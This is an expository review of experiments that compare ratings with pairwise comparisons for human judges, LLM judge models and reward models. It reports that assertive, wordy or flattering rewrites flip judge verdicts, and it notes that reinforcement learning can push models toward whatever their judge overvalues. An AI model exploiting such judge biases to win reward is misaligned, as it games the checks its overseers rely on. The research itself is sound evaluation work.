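There is no true score against which to check ratings of a translation or a chatbot's answer, so most experiments on rating and comparing measure how well judges agree with one another. Noise and differences in how judges use the scale both lower agreement, so a format that raises it has probably reduced one of them. But shared content bias also raises agreement, even though it makes the judgments worse. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer. Unbiased judges choose at random, so any two of them agree half the time. If every judge has a 90 percent chance of picking the longer answer, two judges agree 82 percent of the time.

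### Evidence that comparing raises agreement

In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) asked crowd workers to judge short texts that three computer systems had written from lists of facts. They collected three workers' judgments on each of 100 texts per system. Some workers used a six-point scale. Others used magnitude estimation, in which they saw a reference text with a fixed score and scored the new text in proportion, so a text twice as good got twice the score. Their own method, RankME, added a relative ranking of all the systems' texts to these proportional scores. The table shows the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

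| | Informativeness | Naturalness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| RankME | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

RankME did best on all three questions, but ranking accounts for only part of the gain. For overall quality, most of the improvement came with magnitude estimation alone, without ranking. However, magnitude estimation also involves comparison, because it gives workers a reference text to compare with.

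These figures come from workers who answered one question at a time. When workers answered all three questions together, RankME's agreement on overall quality was only 0.10, so separating the questions mattered far more than changing the format. The six-point scale also had higher agreement than RankME on informativeness in that condition (0.93 versus 0.72).

Judgments of emotion show a similar pattern. In *Grounding Truth via Ordinal Annotation* (Yannakakis and Martínez, 2015), four researchers watched five short videos of people talking to a computer character or playing a video game, and recorded how active and how pleasant each person's emotions seemed. They used two tools. In FeelTrace, they continuously moved a dot around a plane to show the current level of activity and pleasantness. In AffectRank, they clicked one of eight buttons when they noticed a change, such as a shift towards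 more pleasant feelings.

Yannakakis and Martínez measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On pleasantness, AffectRank reached 0.41, well above FeelTrace. But the two tools differ in more than one way. When the pair ignored the direction of change and treated the eight buttons as unrelated categories, alpha fell to between 0.27 and 0.29, which was still higher than FeelTrace's. Some of the gain therefore came from having a few buttons instead of a continuous plane.

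Scale bias may explain some of the rest. FeelTrace scored 0.9 for pleasantness on another measure, Cronbach's alpha, which doesn't fall if one judge always places the dot higher than the others. This suggests the judges saw the same rises and falls but put them at different levels. If so, converting the FeelTrace ratings into rises and falls should have raised Krippendorff's alpha. It did for activity, where FeelTrace roughly caught up with AffectRank, but not for pleasantness. The conversion counted movements as small as 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it may have counted many hand tremors as rises or falls.

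*Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), a review article by the same pair, advises researchers who have only ratings to turn each person's ratings into a ranking and never to compare one person's ratings with another's. This would remove leniency bias without asking anyone to make comparisons.

### Ratings that matched comparisons

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, found almost no difference in agreement between the formats. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two machine translations into English. They chose pairs whose translations were similar in length but differed in quality according to an automatic measure. They recruited 16 university students to rate the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 to choose the better translation in each pair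 or state no preference. Some items came up twice, so the team could check whether judges agreed with themselves. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha:

| | Between judges | Same judge, repeated item |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardised for each judge | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Standardising each judge's ratings, by subtracting the judge's average and dividing by the spread, was enough to put ratings slightly ahead of comparisons. It probably worked better here than it does for conference papers because these students gave hundreds of ratings each. Comparisons have no equivalent correction for a judge's habits. The students who compared were more consistent with themselves, but with so few judges the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

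Rating and comparing differed more in the sources of disagreement than in its overall amount. Some students who rated were very inconsistent, and keeping only the eight most consistent raised alpha to 0.51. The same kind of filter left five students who compared, with an alpha of 0.39. Removing the items that divided judges most, while keeping at least 70 percent of the items, helped comparisons more, raising alpha to 0.35 for comparisons and 0.32 for ratings. Students who compared found it hard to choose between two similarly bad translations. Those who rated struggled to weigh different kinds of error, or to score a long sentence with one serious mistake. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), students gave comparing an average of 5.7 and rating 4.8.

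Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of judgment, using squared error for the standardised ratings and the Bradley–Terry loss for the comparisons. They checked the rewards against the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human one. The rank correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.22 for the rating-based model and 0.13 for the comparison-based one. Reinforcement learning raised the translation system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1 with the rating-based model and to 27.8 with the comparison-based one.

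The students' judgments probably don't explain why ratings did better here. When the team replaced those judgments with scores computed from human reference translations, the gap was even larger, 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons. The test may be partly responsible, because it ranks translations of different sentences together, and comparisons don't fix a common zero level across sentences. The dataset was also tiny, and the researchers suspected overfitting.

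### How often the formats pick different winners

Bansal and colleagues asked a more direct question, whether ratings and comparisons favour the same answer. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them in pairs. Four workers judged each item, and the team combined the verdicts of three of them. The order implied by the ratings differed from the direct comparison in 59.4 percent of pairs. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, as the judge of 42,000 pairs, the figure was 58 percent. (The paper's introduction swaps the two numbers.)

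Those percentages sound alarming, but they count a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement. The paper's full results allow a more useful breakdown:

| | Human judges | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

True reversals are a small share of the total. Ties occur easily on a seven-point scale, especially since about 80 percent of the answers scored above 4. But among the pairs where both formats gave a winner, the human verdicts conflicted about a third of the time, compared with the half expected from random choices.

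Much of this could be ordinary human disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also compared the fourth worker's choice with the majority of the other three when all four made comparisons. Agreement was 62.7 percent, with full credit for the same verdict and half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1 percent, for agreement between the two formats. So switching from ratings to comparisons changed the verdict about as often as switching from three workers to a fourth. This is imperfect evidence that format makes no difference, because a single worker's choice is noisier than a combined verdict from three. But showing a large effect of format would require comparing the 59.4 percent figure with a similar figure for two groups using the same format.

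Other details in the paper also point to close calls. The two answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats gave the same winner, and by 1.28 points when they gave different winners. In another test, workers saw both answers in a pair together and scored each from 1 to 7. The order of the answers differed from the order based on separate ratings in 58 percent of pairs, even though both groups used the same scale. Either seeing the answers together changed people's judgments, or noise and ties produce roughly this much disagreement in this material.

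A smaller set of judgments with written explanations suggests that the format sometimes changes what people look for. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about the word "peeling", with a long list of rules. Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three workers who compared them preferred the second answer, a rambling story about two people and an orange, and one called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Workers who rated the answers separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, mostly because the second broke so many rules. In this case the ratings seem closer to what the prompt asked for. A comparison directs attention to how two answers differ, and a fault they share, like the missing blank, can't decide it.

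Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people use both formats, which avoided the complication of having different judges for each. They took 720 pairs of chatbot replies from a dataset published by Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course rated single replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same replies in pairs. Two students judged each pair. The researchers then converted the ratings into winners and ties and calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

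| | Same verdict | Opposite winners | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, both rating | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two students, both comparing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One student, using both formats | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

They found no evidence that comparisons were more reliable. Before any conversion to winners, kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons that also recorded the size of the difference. The last row of the table shows that a student who changed format agreed with themselves better than two students agreed with each other in either format, so who was judging mattered more than which format they used.

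Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, since students who judged the same replies in both formats matched their own verdicts only 60 percent of the time. But people may also be inconsistent within any one format. The translation students' alphas on repeated items were only 0.40 and 0.51. Nobody in the 2025 study judged the same item twice in the same format, so its data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The same doubt applies to its finding that the pairs on which students disagreed strongly were mostly different in the two formats, because with only two judges per pair, the pairs that look controversial could be due to chance.

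These experiments give little support to Ji and colleagues' assumption that people's comparisons of answers are less noisy than their ratings. Comparisons did better than ratings on some of Shah and colleagues' perceptual tasks, such as judging the areas of circles, but the advantage is small or absent for translations and chatbot replies.

### A test that favours its own format

Bansal and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, using GPT-3.5's judgments because they had too few human ones. Each reward model chose the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts. Human judges evaluated the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two directly or by rating each separately.

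| How people judged the answers | Gain from rating-trained selection | Gain from comparison-trained selection |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are improvements in win rate over a randomly chosen Alpaca answer, which won 33.9 percent of the time when people compared answers. Selection with the comparison-trained reward model gained twice as much as selection with the other model when people compared answers, but slightly less when they rated them. With 553 prompts, chance alone can move each win rate by about 2 points, so the human ratings show no real difference between the two reward models.

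The reversal was clearer when GPT-3.5 judged answers chosen by a different pair of smaller reward models. The rating-trained model won by 47.7 to 42.0 percent when GPT-3.5 rated the answers, and the comparison-trained model won by 47.3 to 43.9 percent when it compared them. The training loss doesn't seem to be responsible, because each model still did better in the test that matched its training data when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained on them with the comparison loss.

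The 11.2-point gain was measured by comparison, so the result may reflect the peculiarities of comparisons. Suppose people tend to reward lively answers when they compare and answers that follow the instructions when they rate, as happened with the "peeling" prompt. A reward model trained on comparisons will then pick livelier answers, which will win when people compare. For the same reason, a model trained on ratings will do well when people rate. Both results would appear whether liveliness or following the instructions was the better quality. Deciding between the formats requires a measure that depends on neither, such as questions with known answers or a record of whether users managed to do what they wanted.

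### Judging candidates together and apart

*When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, Van Geen and Bazerman, 2016) used a hiring experiment to study a content bias, the belief that men are better at mathematics and women are better with words. In the first stage, students did either sums or word-search puzzles in two rounds. In the second, other students acted as employers. The 2012 working paper reports 554 employers.

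An employer saw a candidate's gender and first-round score, along with some filler details. The candidate had solved either 10 problems, which was the average, or 9. The employer could hire the candidate or take someone at random from the pool, and earned a dollar for each problem the hired person solved in the second round. Some employers saw one candidate. Others saw a man and a woman together, one with a score of 10 and the other 9. First-round scores predicted second-round scores well, and gender made no significant difference, so relying on gender was a mistake.

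Employers who saw one candidate relied significantly more on gender stereotypes, while those who saw two relied more on past scores. Comparison did more here than cancel a lenient rater's extra point, because it changed how much weight employers gave to gender and to scores. A fixed bonus for men in mathematics would have affected comparisons too, as a length bonus does. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that people may think more carefully when they can see alternatives, or that the second candidate may supply extra evidence against the stereotype.

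The design favoured comparison in one respect. The two candidates always had different scores, printed as numbers, and the employers knew that the score measured the task they would be paid for. If the scores had been equal, the candidates would have differed only in gender. Judges of chatbot answers rarely have anything as clear as a score. If they can't tell which of two medical answers is correct, they may choose by length or tone.

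Earlier work by the psychologist Christopher Hsee helps explain when viewing options together changes a judgment. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which people set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a special language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. People who saw only one candidate offered, on average, $26,800 to the experienced programmer and $32,700 to the one with high grades. People who saw both offered $33,200 and $31,200 respectively, reversing the order.

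Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Students know what a 4.9 average means, but few people know whether 70 programs is a lot. Seeing 70 next to 10 shows them that it is, so experience counts for more in a joint evaluation. Background knowledge can also make an attribute easier to evaluate. Admissions officers who know nothing about a test will react in much the same way to a score of 590 or 610 seen alone, but if they know that the average is 600, one score looks bad and the other good. A rating guide that describes each level or shows examples might therefore give raters some of the benefit of comparing.

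Joint evaluation can correct plain mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set containing those 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets, they valued the larger one more. But sometimes neither answer is obviously a mistake. In another experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, people considered how to settle a dispute with a neighbour. Seventy-five percent of those who saw both options preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When people saw the options one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal split as more acceptable. Comparing the options made the extra $100 more noticeable and the unfairness less important, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much fairness should count. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring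 B to A*, makes the general point that such reversals don't show whether either way of judging is reliable.

Hsee's theory implies that comparing chatbot answers could lead judges to give more weight to accuracy or to length. If two answers give different dates for the same event, a judge who sees both knows that at least one is wrong and may check, while a judge who sees only one may never suspect a problem. But length is also hard to evaluate alone. Few people know how long an answer about tax law should be, and a 300-word answer looks thorough mainly when it is next to a 100-word one. If judges associate length with quality, comparing could make that bias worse. Bansal and colleagues found no sign of this in their data, where preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. However, their answers were limited to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so length had little chance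 to influence the judges.

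## Experiments with language models as judges

Language models now do much of the judging that companies once paid people to do. A judge model is a language model that a developer prompts or trains to rate or compare answers. Judge models are cheap and fast, so developers use them to rank chatbots and label training data. Any bias in those labels can spread to the models trained on them.

Judge models are also easier to experiment on than people. Researchers can ask one judge to rate an answer and then to compare it with another answer, and the first reply won't influence the second. They can rewrite an answer in a more confident tone without changing the facts, then ask again. If the verdict changes, the change in tone is probably the cause.

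One argument for comparisons is that they remove differences in leniency between raters. This argument is weaker when a single model does all the judging, because constant leniency shifts every score equally and doesn't change the order of the answers. If a judge model's comparisons are better than its ratings, there must be another reason.

### Ranking texts by comparison

In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) first tried to correct the ratings that judge models give. These models give some scores much more often than people do, so the team reweighted each score to match how often people gave it. The average error in coherence scores fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on a set of short stories, but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of news summaries. Most of the disagreement with people therefore remained after the correction.

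They then built PairS, a method that ranks texts by comparison and resembles merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm. PairS ranks small groups of texts, then merges two groups by repeatedly asking the judge model to compare the best remaining text in each. The winner takes the next place in the merged ranking. Ranking sixteen summaries takes at most 49 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

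An early mistake can leave a text permanently in the wrong place. A second version of PairS therefore keeps several partial rankings, trying both orders whenever the judge is unsure. It scores each ranking by multiplying the judge's probabilities that each text beats the one below it, and keeps those with the highest products. Both versions rely on the assumption that the judge's preferences rarely form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

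The table gives the rank correlations between this second version's verdicts on coherence and people's.

| Judge model | Newsroom summaries: scoring, PairS | SummEval summaries: scoring, PairS | HANNA stories: scoring, PairS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.32, 0.55 | 0.23, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.02, 0.43 | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.32, 0.42 | 0.22, 0.38 |
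| GPT-4 | 0.55, 0.64 | 0.44, 0.53 | 0.35, 0.44 |

PairS did better in 11 of the 12 cases. People had judged these texts by scoring them, so PairS didn't benefit from sharing the test's format, an advantage that may have affected Bansal and colleagues' results. Finer scoring didn't close the gap. G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so it can distinguish a 4.1 from a 4.3. With GPT-4 as the judge, it raised the correlation on Newsroom coherence only from 0.55 to 0.58.

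The results were less favourable for consistency, meaning whether a summary stays true to its article. On SummEval, GPT-3.5's correlation fell from 0.49 with direct scoring to 0.45 with PairS, and Mistral's fell from 0.37 to 0.30. Liu and colleagues point out that people gave 86.7 percent of these summaries a 5. PairS therefore had to rank many summaries against each other when most pairs had no difference to find.

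### Scores that bunch together

Ratings have the opposite problem when a judge model gives the same score to answers that differ. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration*, while training models to answer questions about images. They sampled up to six responses to each question, each with its reasoning, and needed the best and the worst for DPO. When judge models scored the responses separately, GPT-4o mini's scores clustered around 1 and 4 and GPT-4o's leaned towards 0 and 5, so many responses got identical scores.

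The judge compared two responses at a time and gave a number from −5 to 5, with positive numbers meaning that the first was better. Each response's total against all the others was then combined with the probability that the model being trained had assigned to it. One round of training on the resulting pairs raised that model's score on MMStar, a test of questions about images, from 34.7 to 36.3. When the same judge scored responses separately, the result was 35.3.

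This one-point gain took much more work, since six responses need 30 comparisons (15 pairs in both orders) but only six separate scores. Comparison helped most with fine visual detail, where the model scored 32.0 instead of 27.2. Wu and colleagues report this gain as 6.4 points, but that figure matches the result from a different judge, which they had trained specifically to compare responses. Separate scoring did better on mathematics, by 31.2 to 29.2.

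### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style sways comparisons more than ratings. They told a language model to rewrite answers to be more assertive, wordier, or more polite and flattering, without changing any facts or correcting any mistakes. For example, one answer to a word problem gives the number of people who boarded a bus as 15 instead of 38. The assertive version begins "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus".

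The judges were four open models, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. They either rated each answer from 1 to 7 or compared two answers, with the option of calling a tie. The researchers ran every comparison with the answers in both orders and combined the results.

The first experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. The researchers recorded which of two answers the judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer, and asked the judge to compare them again. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

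| Style of the rewritten answer | Flips when rating | Flips when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Larger judges were no more resistant than smaller ones. Each judge flipped 32 to 38 percent of its comparisons, averaged over the three styles.

Some of these flips may not be errors, because a more polished answer can be better for the reader even if its facts are the same. Tripathi and colleagues also report no test in which they reworded the losing answer without changing its style. If two answers were almost equally good, any rewording might have changed the verdict.

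The second experiment avoids the first of these problems because it has a correct verdict. Each of 400 prompts asked a question and set three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The answers followed all three rules before and after rewriting, and the researchers told the judges to consider only these rules and ignore length, so the correct verdict was a tie. The four judges gave ties in 85 to 93 percent of cases when rating the answers, but in only 2 to 7 percent when comparing them. Assertiveness was the most effective style with the larger judges, while the smaller ones often favoured wordiness.

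### How much of the robustness is coarseness

A judge that gave every answer a 5 would look perfectly robust because it would always tie and never flip, but it would be useless. Whole-number ratings have a milder form of this problem. Suppose an assertive tone adds 0.2 points to a judge's assessment in either format, and two equally good answers deserve a 5.1. The assertive one gets 5.3, both scores round to 5, and the ratings tie. When comparing the two directly, the judge picks the assertive answer. The bias is the same size in both formats, but rounding hides it in the ratings. Rounding would also hide a real 0.2-point difference in quality.

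Tripathi and colleagues describe weighting the seven possible scores by their probabilities, as G-Eval does. This gives fractional scores that would almost never be identical, so the researchers presumably rounded them before counting ties.

Another of their experiments suggests that the ratings missed real differences. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots, made the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive, and ranked all six again. The three chatbots climbed sharply when ranked by comparisons, while the ranking by ratings was much more stable. But the stable ranking was of little use, because even before the answers were changed it had wrongly put GPT-4 among the bottom three, below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model.

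Coarseness can't explain everything. In a further test, one answer followed all three formatting rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. When the researchers made the worse answer assertive, the two large judges' comparisons became much less accurate, especially when that answer broke only one or two rules. Their ratings were about as accurate as before, and a judge that gave every answer the same score would have failed this test. The task suits ratings, however, because a judge can count the broken rules in one answer without seeing another. It is harder to decide whether an explanation is clear enough without seeing another.

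### Ordinary pairs and deceptive pairs

Comparisons agreed with people more than scores did in the PairS experiments, but Tripathi and colleagues found comparisons easier to fool. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found both results with the same judges on different test material. They used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench and 319 deceptive pairs from LLMBar. In each deceptive pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the human label.

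| Judge model | Deceptive pairs, rating | Deceptive pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, rating | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Every judge was more accurate when rating than when comparing on the deceptive pairs, and the reverse was true on the ordinary pairs. GPT-3.5's comparisons were less accurate than chance on the deceptive pairs. But the gap between rating and comparing on those pairs shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so current models, which are much stronger, may show little of this effect.

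The results on the deceptive pairs are good evidence that coarse scores don't fully explain the differences between ratings and comparisons. Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted ratings for these pairs, which made exact ties very unlikely, and the ratings still won. On MT-Bench they used whole-number ratings, and ties probably made those ratings somewhat less accurate. They checked this on 358 other ordinary pairs, using weighted ratings and allowing no ties. Comparisons still did better, but with GPT-4o they led by only 93.9 to 90.2 percent. These pairs were also easier, so the narrower gap can't all be due to the finer scores.

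Jeong and colleagues suggest that comparing draws a judge towards superficial differences, much as an interviewer might choose a more fluent candidate over one with better technical skills. This may do little harm on ordinary pairs, because better answers are often more detailed and better written too. In the deceptive pairs, the more attractive answer is wrong by design. Reinforcement learning could make ordinary answers more like the deceptive ones, because it rewards a model for whatever its judge overvalues. The MT-Bench labels also come from people comparing answers, so if people and judge models both favour a confident tone, agreement caused by that shared bias counts as accuracy.

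Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain its comparisons, then read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 cases, the judge accurately described the worse answer's weaknesses but still chose that answer.

Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge assess each answer in writing without seeing the other, then compare the two with both assessments available. In one case, the instruction asked for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer listed many applications, and the other described a robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 discussed both answers together, it preferred the list for its breadth. With PREPAIR, it assessed the list alone, objected that the instruction had asked for one example, and ultimately preferred the answer about the vacuum cleaner.

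On the deceptive pairs, having the judge read and assess each answer separately raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36 to 54 percent. To check that separate reading was responsible, Jeong and colleagues also had the judge write two assessments in the same format with both answers in view, and accuracy reached only 38 percent. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from either version. The paper reports an average improvement of 24 percent across six models, which is a relative figure. The average gain is about 11 percentage points, or 9 with the higher of the two baselines that the paper gives for Llama 3.1.

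On the ordinary pairs, PREPAIR barely changed the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and lowered that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini by about 3 points each. It also requires an extra call to the model for each answer, although a developer can reuse an assessment whenever that answer appears in a new comparison. On the deceptive pairs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were still slightly more accurate when they simply rated each answer than when they used PREPAIR.

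### The order of the answers

When judge models compare answers, they also often favour one because it comes first or second. This bias can't arise when they rate a single answer. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their study partly because this bias was so pronounced in them.

The usual correction is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and average the results. If a judge gives A an 80 percent chance of winning when A comes first and a 40 percent chance when it comes second, the average is 60 percent, and A wins. Liu and colleagues found that this correction improved PairS for all three judges they tested. Mistral's correlation with human judgments on SummEval coherence rose from 0.26 to 0.33, though most of the other gains were about 0.02 or less. The correction also doubles the number of comparisons.

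Averaging works less well when the judge is overconfident. If the judge gives answer A a 100 percent chance of being better when A is listed first and a 0 percent chance when it is listed second, the average is 50 percent, so the two judgments together don't show which answer is better. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's small gains from averaging to its extreme probabilities.

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a bias towards their content, because an assertive answer is just as assertive when it is shown second. Tripathi and colleagues used both orders for every comparison, and more than a third of their comparisons still flipped.

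When a judge sees more than two answers at once, its preference between two of them can also depend on the others. When Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to rank three answers and then replaced the third, the order of the other two reversed in 7 percent of cases. When the replaced answer came first in the list, the figure was 13.5 percent.

### Judging research proposals

Most of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and a careful reader could check the answers to many of their tasks against explicit rules. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives newer models the much harder task of choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. This task has no answer key, so the study measures the models' agreement with experienced researchers.

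A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each. At first, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. The test consists of comparisons, but its labels come from ratings, which Baig and colleagues used to pick out the clear cases.

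They estimated that other researchers would match these labels 77 percent of the time. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who supplied the label. The two scores in a pair often came from different people, so differences in leniency could reverse the order. When they used only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. The increase is consistent with scale bias lowering the 77 percent figure, but this check covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

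The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time when it compared proposals and 58 percent when it scored them one at a time, so the format made almost no difference. The amount of reasoning mattered much more. With the least reasoning, the model matched the labels 48 percent of the time when comparing and 46 percent when scoring. Swapping the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to be less accurate even when their probabilities were averaged over both orders.

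The models also had a content bias. They often focused on how well each proposal answered its question about a research problem, although the instructions told both researchers and models not to. This focus seemed to drive 42 percent of the models' explanations when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5 percent when the questions differed. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69 percent accuracy.

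A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The test also had only 92 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a model that guessed at random would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, but they aren't fully independent because some proposals appear in up to ten of them.

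Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time. Baig and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from so few pairs which model judges research better.

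## Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons

A reward model learns from thousands of judgments, so random errors in individual judgments partly cancel out. A format that produces slightly better judgments may therefore make little difference to the reward model.

### Learning from clips of robots and games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour, taking three to five seconds on average. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. Meanwhile, the robot or game-playing program trained on the model's rewards, and the contractors compared clips of its latest behaviour. With 700 comparisons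 per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

The team chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. In one control experiment, a program that knew the true reward replaced the people. It supplied either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict the totals by minimizing squared error. These totals had no leniency, noise or rounding, and they determined every comparison. Comparisons still worked much better than exact totals in simulated robotics.

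Christiano and colleagues suggest that the rewards varied too much in size to predict easily. Under squared error, a 10 percent miss on a clip worth 100 adds a hundred times as much to the loss as a 10 percent miss on a clip worth 10, so the largest rewards dominate training. For Atari, the team had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, and neither ratings nor comparisons did consistently better across the games.

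The advantage in robotics therefore came from the training target, not from better judgments. Developers can get the same advantage by turning scores into pairs, without collecting comparisons. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites work in which training on such pairs worked better than predicting the scores directly, for example at ranking speech recordings by quality.

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested ratings by real people on similar robots. Each of 20 participants spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. They averaged 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute, which White and colleagues take as a sign that rating is easier. But a comparison covers two clips, so participants judged 17.4 clips a minute when comparing. The Mechanical Turk workers in Shah and colleagues' experiments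 were faster at comparing than at rating, but they had to rate with numbers, which takes more thought than choosing between "good" and "bad".

The training method also removes some scale bias. It sets the boundary between "bad" and "good" so that the reward model puts the same share of clips in each class as the participant did. If a lenient participant calls 80 percent of clips good, the boundary moves down, and the rewards stay on the same scale. Each robot learned from one person, so differences between people couldn't reverse the order of two clips.

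Robots trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. The evidence is limited, with only seven participants on each of the two tasks that had a measurable reward. The advantage of ratings looks clearer among the three best participants on each task, but White and colleagues selected those three after seeing the results. Participants found comparing more demanding and discouraging than rating, but liked the two formats equally.

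Using more than two rating levels can help. When one of the researchers did the rating, a running robot learned better from ratings with three to seven levels than from ratings with two or eight. But however many levels there are, the ratings don't distinguish between clips in the same class. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out that White and colleagues' loss pulls the predicted rewards of all clips in a class toward the middle of that class.

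In a larger experiment with simulated judges, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback in ten environments, with datasets of equal size. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions, which assign a value to a whole cluster of similar situations, usually worked best but would be hard to collect from people. Adding noise to the feedback hurt models trained on ratings and on comparisons more than those trained on descriptions. But the simulated ratings had no scale bias and the comparisons left out close pairs, so the experiment did not test the usual difficulty of either format.

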